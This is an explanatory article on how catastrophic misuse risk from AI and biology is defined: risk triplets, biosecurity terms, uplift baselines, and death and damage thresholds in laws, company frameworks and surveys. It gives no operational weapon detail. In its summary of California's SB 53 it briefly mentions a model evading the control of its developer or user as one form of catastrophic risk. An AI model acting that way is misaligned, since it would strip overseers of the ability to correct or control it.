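# How catastrophic misuse risks from AI and biology are defined: threat scenarios, thresholds and shared terms

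## What is a catastrophic misuse risk?

A catastrophic misuse risk is the possibility that someone will deliberately use a technology to cause harm on a very large scale. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase often refers to biological weapons. The concern is that an AI system might help a person or group start a disease outbreak that they could not have started without it. Lists of these risks also tend to include cyberattacks and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislators have written the idea into statutes, AI companies have based safety rules on it, and specialists in biological weapons worked on versions of it long before chatbots existed. These groups differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic, whose misuse counts, and what baseline to use when assessing claims that AI has increased the risk.

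"Risk" was hard to define well before the word was applied to AI. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define it soon after the society was founded. The committee gave up after four years, and its final report advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. Kaplan drew two half-serious "theorems" from such episodes: half of the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half come from people using different words with the same meaning.

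The term "systemic risk" currently has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for harms that follow from the wide use of AI across society, such as lost jobs. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, according to a footnote in the same report. An AI-assisted biological attack could easily be a systemic risk under the Act's definition, but it is not one under the report's.

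### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan had earlier helped to write a definition that analysts still use. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes one scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

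R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the same definition for quantitative work, while allowing that people define risk in several ways.

Take a bicycle that its owner leaves outside a library for an afternoon, with invented numbers:

| What can happen | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | $0 |
| Someone knocks it over | 5% | $20 |
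| Someone steals it | 1% | $600 |

An owner who thinks only of clumsy passers-by expects to lose $1 on average, which is 5% of $20. Adding theft to the list raises the average loss to $7, even though the bicycle and the street are the same. The question "how big is the risk?" has no answer until somebody writes the list, and two people with different lists can argue about the size of the risk for a long time without noticing that their lists differ.

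Kaplan and Garrick thought the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" was misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A 5% chance of losing $20 and a 1-in-600 chance of losing $600 both have an expected loss of $1, yet most people would treat them differently. Nearly all the concern about catastrophic risks is about rare, enormous losses, which a single average hides. Kaplan and Garrick instead drew a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

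They also distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. In these terms, a dangerous ability in an AI model is a hazard, and measuring the ability alone does not measure the risk. They also held that risk is relative to the observer. A man in Los Angeles saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake there. Two honest assessors can therefore report different risks if they have different information.

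Critics of an earlier study of nuclear reactor safety objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and Kaplan and Garrick agreed. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability given that nothing in it has happened so far. That evidence is less reassuring for misuse than for reactors, because an attacker may deliberately look for a scenario that the defenders left out.

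Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied the triplet of scenario, probability and consequence to biology by pairing each scenario with one in which the actor also has AI. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence and the other does not fall by more. To try out the calculation, Walsh used data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks and experts scored the answers for accuracy. Half the participants had only the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success at five successive steps, multiplied them together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed 100,000 deaths if every step succeeded. The result was 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

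Walsh calls the exercise theoretical, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. By Walsh's account, OpenAI's team had found no statistical difference between the two groups. Expected deaths of 500 and 1,700, out of an assumed 100,000, imply overall probabilities of 0.5% and 1.7%. If all five steps were equally hard, the chance of success at each would be about 35% in one group and 44% in the other, so an increase of a little over a quarter at each step more than triples the overall probability. The result also depends on the assumed death toll. If it were 1,000 instead of 100,000, the same scores would yield 12 extra deaths instead of 1,200. The figures are per attempt, with no estimate of how many people would try, and someone with a good written plan is still some way from carrying it out. The method is still useful because it states each assumption openly, so critics can find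 it and change it.

### Misuse, accident and structure

A list of scenarios can mix very different causes of harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when someone makes a fake video to disrupt an election. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions, which can lead to harm even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as intended. The paper's example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not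 at all, and so contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive moves.

One event can fit more than one category of risk. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the simple division into misuse and accident directs attention to the last step before the harm. If a developer rushes out a model because a rival has released one, and a customer then uses it for a biological attack, competition contributed to the harm as well as misuse.

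Negligence is harder to classify as either accident or misuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk ("x-risk") on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter put negligent but unintended disasters between the two categories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that "accident" already leaves room for blame when a product fails, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. This disagreement has limited bearing on the definition of misuse, which depends on whether the person who caused the harm intended it. Under that definition, a careless developer may deserve blame for someone else's misuse but has not committed misuse.

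"Catastrophic risk" is a broader term than "catastrophic misuse", and at least one legislature has used it that way. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by a stated level of deaths, injuries or property damage and by how a model contributes to that harm (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online collection of AI governance documents). The definition includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the help with weapons is plainly misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

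### Biosecurity, biosafety and dual use

Biologists use the terms biosecurity and biosafety to separate deliberate misuse from accidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines biosecurity in *What is Biosecurity* as the rules and working habits that guard against "the deliberate misuse of biology". It treats accidents as a matter of biosafety. The same disease could result from a biosecurity failure, if a technician took a dangerous sample out of a laboratory to hurt people, or from a biosafety failure, if the technician carried it out on a sleeve without knowing.

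Other institutions define biosecurity differently. NTI reports that the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations uses the term for the analysis and management of risks to human, animal and plant life and health, and associated risks to the environment. This definition does not depend on intent, so it covers a crop disease carried by the wind, which NTI's definition excludes. NTI adds that the agricultural meaning predominates in many parts of the world, including Southeast Asia, so officials who meet to discuss "AI and biosecurity" may well have different subjects in mind. The World Health Organization's 2006 definition of "laboratory biosecurity" is narrower, covering the protection and control of valuable biological materials inside laboratories, and has no obvious place for AI models.

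"Dual use" has a similar history. NTI credits the World Health Organization with an early definition, under which research is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. Walsh uses the term for technologies that can serve both beneficial and malicious purposes. These definitions differ because a military use can be benign, as when an army develops a vaccine for its soldiers, and a civilian use can be malicious, as when a cult sets out to kill people. Walsh's definition is the useful one when the concern is misuse by private individuals.

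By that standard, much biological AI is dual-use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would behave and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but it warns that such capabilities could be misused. It also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Because the dual-use label fits so many useful tools, a regulator cannot rely on it alone to decide which ones to restrict. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the label identifies a hazard but does not give the probability of harm.

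### Two kinds of AI

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) set out the usual distinction between the two broad kinds of AI in these discussions, large language models and biological design tools. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools, a term the paper introduced, learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. Language models mainly spread existing knowledge to more people, while design tools mainly increase what experts can do, and so increase the maximum possible harm. If both advance together, more people could become able to cause more severe harm.

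In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter for the news site Transformer describes encountering this difference. The reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. A chatbot could explain the terms, but doing anything with the results would have taken far more expertise.

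In terms of the risk triplet, Sandbrink claims that language models chiefly raise probabilities, because more people could succeed, while design tools chiefly raise consequences. Walsh accepts only part of this, arguing that nothing shows AI can reach designs that traditional engineering could not, in principle, reach with enough trial and error. Until someone shows that it can, Walsh would assume equal consequences and look for the effect of design tools in time and cost, which belong to the probability term. Sandbrink was cautious too and called the risks "still largely speculative". In 2023 it was an open question whether language models taught dual-use topics any better than a search engine did. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a government that thinks design tools raise the possible consequences will worry about well-equipped experts, while one that does not will worry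 mostly about how many people can get help.

The two kinds of tool are also merging. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, notes that language models with access to software can now run biological programs and analyse data on their own. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to question agents that run specialised biological tools and explain the output in plain language. Sandbrink had considered this possible, and had suggested that language models with extra training on biological data might one day be the most powerful design tools. The distinction is therefore more useful for describing two effects than for classifying products.

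### What depends on the definition

Uplift is how much an AI system increases an actor's ability over the baseline, which is what the same actor could do without that system. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer promises further assessment or safeguards.

Companies act on such definitions. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer that asked whether a model would help experts rather than novices, or that waited for proof that it would help, would have run different tests and might have released the same model without the additional safeguards.

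A law's reach also depends on its definitions. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to "frontier models", which must be general in their output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A specialised design tool would be unlikely to meet that definition, however capable it was. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some predictors of molecular structure, including AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Senate Bill 53 also leaves large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

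The statute also sets a baseline. Information that a model gives out does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the Beam model, uses a different baseline. It judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial relative to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and rated the risk "Limited". Under that baseline, each new model may add almost nothing to the last, even if the series as a whole lets a person do far more than they could with books and a search engine.

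Researchers comparing studies face the same difficulty. OpenAI's experiment measured how much a chatbot helped beyond the internet alone, while the Beam assessment measured how much one model helped beyond other models. Both results are called uplift, but a model could provide no uplift over other models and still provide a large uplift over the internet.

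## How much harm makes an event catastrophic?

Published definitions of a catastrophe set the threshold anywhere from about 50 deaths to about 800 million. They differ on how large the damage, x in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, must be before an event counts. Two analysts can therefore agree on how likely an outbreak is and how many people it would kill, but disagree about whether it would be catastrophic. Some definitions contain no number and depend on what would happen to governments and societies.

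### A definition without a death toll

The best-known definition without a numerical threshold comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), the center described global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) as events in which biological agents could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. If unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering, loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations, social stability or global security. Natural pandemics, laboratory escapes and deliberate attacks can all qualify.

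*A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name Would Smell As Sweet* (2017), an article on the infectious disease news site ContagionLive, reports that the Center preferred a range of bad outcomes, including infertility, to a specific number of deaths. The article says that only a handful of events truly fit the definition. HIV/AIDS might, depending on one's perspective, but the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak would not.

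The H1N1 case shows that loss of control is not enough by itself, as does the common cold, which no one can control. Health authorities could not contain H1N1, partly because of poor vaccine delivery, according to Palmer, Tiu and colleagues in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of ten commentaries published with the Center's article in the journal *Health Security*. If H1N1 still fails to qualify, the reason must be that the harm was not extraordinary. The definition sets no level for "extraordinary" harm, so anyone applying it has to choose one.

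The control test also ties the definition to the state of medicine and public health. An outbreak that nobody could stop this year might be manageable in ten years, once a vaccine exists. Palmer and colleagues drew attention to the reverse case, in which fragile health systems let a manageable biological risk grow into a GCBR. Whether a given misuse scenario would be a GCBR therefore depends partly on hospitals, vaccine factories and the people who run them, as well as on the attacker and the tools.

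### What the replies would change

Palmer and colleagues agreed with the Center that deaths should not be the only measure, and doubted that deaths were even the best one. A disease that disabled people for years might do more damage than one that killed them, because its victims could not work and would need expensive care. They also objected to the word "sudden". Several small events, together or in sequence, could add up to a catastrophe even if none would qualify alone, and so could a biological event combined with another kind of event, such as a cyberattack. They also wanted slow damage to a population's health to count.

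The same commentary called for more specific definitions of catastrophic outcomes, and for ways to measure them, because the Center had not said firmly which past or possible events were GCBRs. Its proposals to drop "sudden" and count harms other than deaths make this somewhat harder, since they include more kinds of event and each new kind needs its own measure. Palmer and colleagues accepted that precise thresholds might not be available, but thought that naming the factors that drive the risk could still help people decide where to intervene.

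Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the Center's work on GCBRs, focused on a narrower category. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Yassif (2017) was concerned with events that could permanently change the course of civilisation and damage its long-term potential. She discussed pandemics with more than 100 million deaths, which she expected to set off further failures in the systems people rely on, and other ways such lasting damage could occur. A pandemic that overwhelmed every government for three years before the world recovered could meet the Center's definition but not Yassif's. The difference matters to funders because they have to choose between preparing for the most likely pandemics and preparing for the few that might do permanent damage.

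Connell (2017), in *The Challenge of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, placed GCBRs within the wider class of global catastrophic risks and pointed to a 2016 report that sets a numerical threshold for harm, by two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. She also asked what responsibilities scientists have in regulating powerful new methods.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said in another reply that if a single biological event killed 100 million people in the next 50 years, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its size at the start. A death-toll threshold is therefore of little use to officials in the first weeks of an outbreak. The control test may not be much more useful, because an outbreak that later escapes control can look containable while there are only a few cases.

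Later definitions have moved closer to Yassif's. In a report on how to communicate about GCBRs, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) briefly describes them as biological developments that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilisation. This short description omits the control test. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, written for NTI, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) define GCBRs as events of tremendous scale that could severely damage civilisation and might threaten its long-term survival. They regard COVID-19, which killed millions of people and caused trillions of dollars in losses, as a warning shot. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions would withstand a global catastrophe, applies the term to mass casualties together with severe disruption on a continental or global scale. It suggests that direct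 deaths could reach tens or hundreds of millions or more, and that many other people could then die as hospitals, supply chains and farms fail.

The acronym GCBR has stayed the same while its definition has changed. Someone who calls an event a GCBR may mean that governments could not control it or that civilisation might not recover from it, and the second is a much stronger claim.

### Levels set in numbers

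*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. It also gives figures that roughly mark the threshold. An event that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, but one that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be. The book leaves everything in between vague. This range is wide, since its upper end is a thousand times its lower end, but it at least shows which cases are open to argument.

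The Global Priorities Project's 2016 report instead used a share of the population, counting events that would kill about a tenth of the people in the world or have a comparable impact. A tenth is now about 820 million people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), another *Health Security* commentary, set the threshold "loosely" at 100 million deaths. Its scale has six overlapping steps: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risks and existential risks, which it limits to human extinction.

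Whether a past epidemic counts as catastrophic can depend on whether the threshold is a share of the population or a fixed number of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the sixth-century plague of Justinian killed about 25 million people, more than a tenth of those then alive. That meets the Global Priorities Project's threshold but falls well short of 100 million deaths. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, around 3% of the world's population, so it meets neither threshold, though it easily passes Bostrom and Ćirković's. Smallpox may have killed ten times as many people as the 1918 influenza during the twentieth century, but over decades, so whether it counts as one event also depends on the definition.

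Writers on AI often set the level much lower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, uses a higher figure for deaths. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least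 a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody did more to prevent it. The number fell to 5 if people adopted pragmatic precautions (University of Queensland, 2026).

The top level of the survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also includes intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy, and sets no number for them. An expert could therefore give a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anybody. Quoting that result as "a 10% chance of a million deaths" would misstate what the expert estimated.

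The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), another survey from the same months, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, about the chance of a major AI-driven event before the end of 2050. The event had to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The two surveys' results are easy to confuse because both definitions include a $100 billion threshold. But their thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of 20,000, and they cover different periods, so the 62% and the 10% do not conflict.

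### Levels set in law

Legislators have mostly chosen low numbers. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, now uses the same figures, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments lowered that number to match California's.

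Both laws are about risk, so they apply before an event has caused more than 50 casualties. A developer must consider whether its model could materially contribute to harm on that scale. An outbreak with 20 deaths could reveal a catastrophic risk under these laws if it could easily have killed 200. Conversely, a developer might learn little about the risk it should have foreseen from an event that passed the threshold after a chain of freak accidents.

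The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal officials to assess global catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, at the global scale, and it sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. Federal and California law therefore both define catastrophic risk, but an event that meets the federal definition may be many thousands of times larger than the smallest event that meets California's.

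The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, gives no minimum death toll in its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The description covers models that enable accidents as well as deliberate attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. "Significantly" refers to how much a model changes those barriers or that impact. The Code leaves developers to set their own measurable levels of acceptable risk.

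### Injuries, dollars and single incidents

Most of these numerical definitions offer two ways to qualify, one through human casualties and one through money. Dividing the money by the casualties gives the rate at which each definition in effect trades one for the other:

| Definition | Human harm | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
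| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

Probably nobody intended these rates, and it would be unfair to read them as prices for a life. But where the rate is low, an event will often meet the cost threshold before the death threshold. A frightening outbreak that shut ports and airports could cost $100 billion while killing a few thousand people, and its cost would make it catastrophic on the MIT and Queensland survey's figures. An event will usually meet the death threshold first where the rate is high, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

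A definition can also require both kinds of harm. *Definition of large-scale disasters*, from the international road association PIARC, cites the Chinese academician Ma Zongjin, who reserves the term for disasters with more than 10,000 deaths and direct losses of more than 10 billion yuan. Because a disaster must meet both thresholds, an epidemic that killed 20,000 poor people and destroyed little property would not qualify.

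Diseases usually make many more people seriously ill than they kill, so a definition that counts serious injuries as well as deaths can cover much smaller events. An attack that killed 5 people and seriously injured 50 others would pass California's threshold with 55 casualties, but would reach only a tenth of a 50-death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's question counts only deaths.

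The phrase "a single incident" also means that California's statute does not add separate crimes together. Anterola and colleagues cite the FBI's count of 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. The total is more than sixteen times California's $1 billion threshold, but the average loss is about $19,000. Even if AI had caused all of these losses, they would not necessarily include a catastrophe under the statute. For cybercrime worldwide, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The low end equals the $100 billion threshold in the two surveys, so a forecaster who adds up a year's losses could report that AI-assisted crime is catastrophic, while one who looks for a single large event would not.

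For biology, this question brings us back to Palmer and colleagues' objection to the word "sudden". Suppose an attacker causes ten small outbreaks over two years, each with 40 casualties. The total of 400 is eight times California's threshold, but each outbreak falls below it. A court would have to decide whether they were ten incidents or one campaign.

### Three invented events

Suppose someone deliberately starts three outbreaks, each with material help from a frontier AI model. The first kills 60 people in one city before doctors contain it. The second kills 5,000 people in several countries and takes health authorities months to stop. The third kills 12 million people worldwide over two years. No government stops it, but governments keep functioning throughout. The table below counts only deaths, not injuries or financial losses, and shows whether each outbreak would be catastrophic,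 or meet the nearest equivalent term, under each definition.

| Definition | 60 deaths | 5,000 deaths | 12 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | Yes |
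| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | No, an "event" | No, a "disaster" | No, a "crisis" |
| Global Priorities Project | No | No | No, unless the impact is comparable to losing a tenth of humanity |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2017 | No | No | Probably |
| Yassif and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | Doubtful |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | No | No | Arguable |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the model's contribution | Depends on the model's contribution | Depends on the model's contribution |

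Most of the scholarly definitions exclude the outbreak with 5,000 deaths, although it would kill more people than the attacks of 11 September 2001 did and newspapers would call it a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition and the state laws include it. An AI company and a specialist in global catastrophic risk could therefore both be right if the company said that its model had contributed to severe harm and the specialist said that no global catastrophe had taken place.

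Some of the answers would change with more information. If the first outbreak left 3,000 people gravely injured as well as killing 60, it would meet OpenAI's definition. If the second cost more than $100 billion, it would meet the MIT and Queensland survey's. The entries in the last column that depend on a definition's wording would be hard to settle even with full information about the outbreak, because they depend on how much damage a civilisation has to suffer to meet the definition.

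COVID-19 is a close real counterpart to the outbreak with 12 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that it was associated with around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on the moral duties of states, cites this estimate and concludes that even COVID-19 has not had a very significant impact on the world compared with the worst biological events that might still come. Yet the pandemic was global, was beyond the control of governments for long periods, and did lasting economic harm, which are the main elements of the Johns Hopkins definition. It would also be a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million deaths. Since the definitions disagree about the largest biological event that most living people remember, they are unlikely to agree about hypothetical events.

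### Why the levels are so far apart

These definitions serve different purposes. Legislators in California wanted developers to prepare for attacks that could plausibly happen in the next few years. Philanthropists and philosophers wanted to know which dangers might ruin the long-term future. Disaster managers have their own scales. On one by the engineer Mohamed Gad-el-Hak, which PIARC reproduces, a disaster is "medium" at 10 to 100 casualties, "enormous" at 1,000 to 10,000, and "extraordinary", the top category, above that. An outbreak with 12,000 casualties and one with 12 million therefore fall in the same category, which is not a problem if the scale's users mostly handle floods and earthquakes.

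Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, which found that each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about three times less likely. In that research's formula, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x to the power of −0.5. By this rough estimate, about 1 attack in 7 would kill more than 50 people, 1 in 1,000 would kill more than a million, and 1 in 10,000 would kill more than 100 million. Attacks that meet Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold for "catastrophic" would therefore be about 1,400 times rarer than attacks that meet California's.

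Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation naive, and no historical attack comes close to its upper end. The formula also covers only attacks that kill at least one person, which excludes many real attempts and hoaxes. The fractions are therefore not reliable forecasts, but they do show that a probability of "catastrophe" is meaningless unless its author states the level of harm.

The same formula explains why some people prefer a high level. When the chance of a larger toll falls off this slowly, most of the expected deaths come from the few very largest events. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible might therefore concentrate on those events and regard a 50-death level as a distraction. A regulator has good reasons to prefer the low level. If a law applied only to risks of 100 million deaths, a developer could argue that nobody had shown its model to pose one, and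 it would have no duty to deal with smaller, more likely attacks. The low level also covers larger events, since a model that could help to kill millions could also help to kill 51 people. But it puts very different dangers under one name, and a developer that meets the minimum requirements for the smallest may have done much too little about the largest.

### A number or a description

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that different people can apply it and get the same answer. Forecasters need this because nobody can score a prediction about a "severe" event unless the parties have agreed what would count. Comparing misuse risks by expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues propose, also requires numbers. They calculate expected harm for each route to harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm from each success, so the harm has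 to be a quantity rather than a description such as "severe damage to civilisation".

However, a numerical threshold is harder to check than it looks. Governments reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly a third of the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths for those years. On Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, the pandemic was a global catastrophe if we use the excess-death estimate, but it falls in the vague zone if we use the reported total. A definition that uses a death toll therefore also has to specify who counts the deaths, by what method and over what period. None of the definitions above specifies all three in its headline figure.

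Critics of numerical thresholds also worry about false precision. There is no moral difference between 50 casualties and 51, and a company assessing a new model has no casualties to count, only scenarios and guesses. Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a threshold. But an imprecise estimate causes trouble only when its range includes the threshold. If a company thinks that a successful attack would kill between 1,000 and 1 million people, it knows that the harm would exceed California's threshold and fall short of the Global Priorities Project's. Similarly, Walsh's assumption of 100,000 deaths is far above the state laws' threshold and a tenth of the MIT and Queensland survey's, so a reader can tell which definitions would be satisfied without trusting the figure very much.

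A description can include harms that a death toll misses. In his reply, Dylan George, who worked on biological threats at the investment firm IQT, valued the Johns Hopkins definition because it considered how a biological event could destabilise countries and international security. A disease might kill relatively few people and still bring down governments, or disable enough workers to cause a long economic depression. A death count would include these outcomes only through the deaths that followed. Adding a threshold for financial losses would help capture the depression but do little to capture the fall of governments.

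Descriptions, though, leave more room than numbers for people to choose the reading that suits them. Even with decades of data, well-informed people can disagree about whether HIV/AIDS fits a description. A developer with a product to release would have a strong reason to read "harm civilisation at the global scale" narrowly, while an official who wanted to block the release could read it broadly, and neither would be lying. If the threshold were 50 casualties, they would have to argue about the size and likelihood of the harm, which evidence can at least narrow down.

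People who record ordinary disasters use both numerical thresholds and signs of lost control. The OFDA/CRED International Disaster Database, according to lecture material from the University of Pittsburgh, defines a disaster as a situation that overwhelms local capacity and calls for outside help. It includes an event that meets any one of four tests: 10 people reported killed, 100 reported affected, a declared state of emergency, or a call for international assistance. Anyone can look up the last two, so the compilers do not have to judge for themselves whether a government was overwhelmed.

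The approach would suit biological catastrophes better than a number or a description alone, because it would include a social collapse with few deaths and still give outsiders something to check. It would need to be adapted for global catastrophes. A country in trouble can publicly ask other countries for help, but in a global catastrophe every country might be in trouble, with nobody left to ask. The definition would therefore need other signs, such as how many national health services had stopped treating ordinary patients, and a threshold for that number.

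## Why do nuclear and chemical weapons have agreed definitions when AI and biological misuse do not?

For nuclear and chemical weapons, governments agreed on things that inspectors can check before any attack, such as whether a plant can account for all its plutonium or why a factory is making a toxic chemical. They have never agreed how many deaths would make a nuclear or chemical attack catastrophic. Biological weapons have had a treaty definition since 1972, but governments have no comparable way to check it. For AI misuse, they have neither a treaty definition nor a way to check one.

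### A quantity of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material only for purposes their agreements allow. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which the IAEA does not regard as directly usable in a weapon.

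Inspectors plan their work around these amounts, aiming to do enough checks at each facility to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during an accounting period. They also work to deadlines, which are shorter for material closer to being usable in a weapon. An older safeguards text on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website gives goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside used fuel, and one year for material that would need more processing.

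The rules also cover small losses that add up. If a plant lost 700 grams of plutonium every month, inspectors using a one-year accounting period would find 8.4 kg missing and treat the total as a significant quantity. The IAEA sets the period over which inspectors add up plutonium losses, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 does not say when a series of small outbreaks should be counted together.

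The IAEA also avoids two questions that make AI misuse hard to assess: what an actor intends and how skilled it is. Its analysis of the routes to a weapon "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". When it sets how often inspectors visit, it assumes that any state might already be able to turn diverted material into a form suitable for a weapon. People assessing AI misuse cannot make the same assumption, because uplift would always be zero if every attacker were already fully capable.

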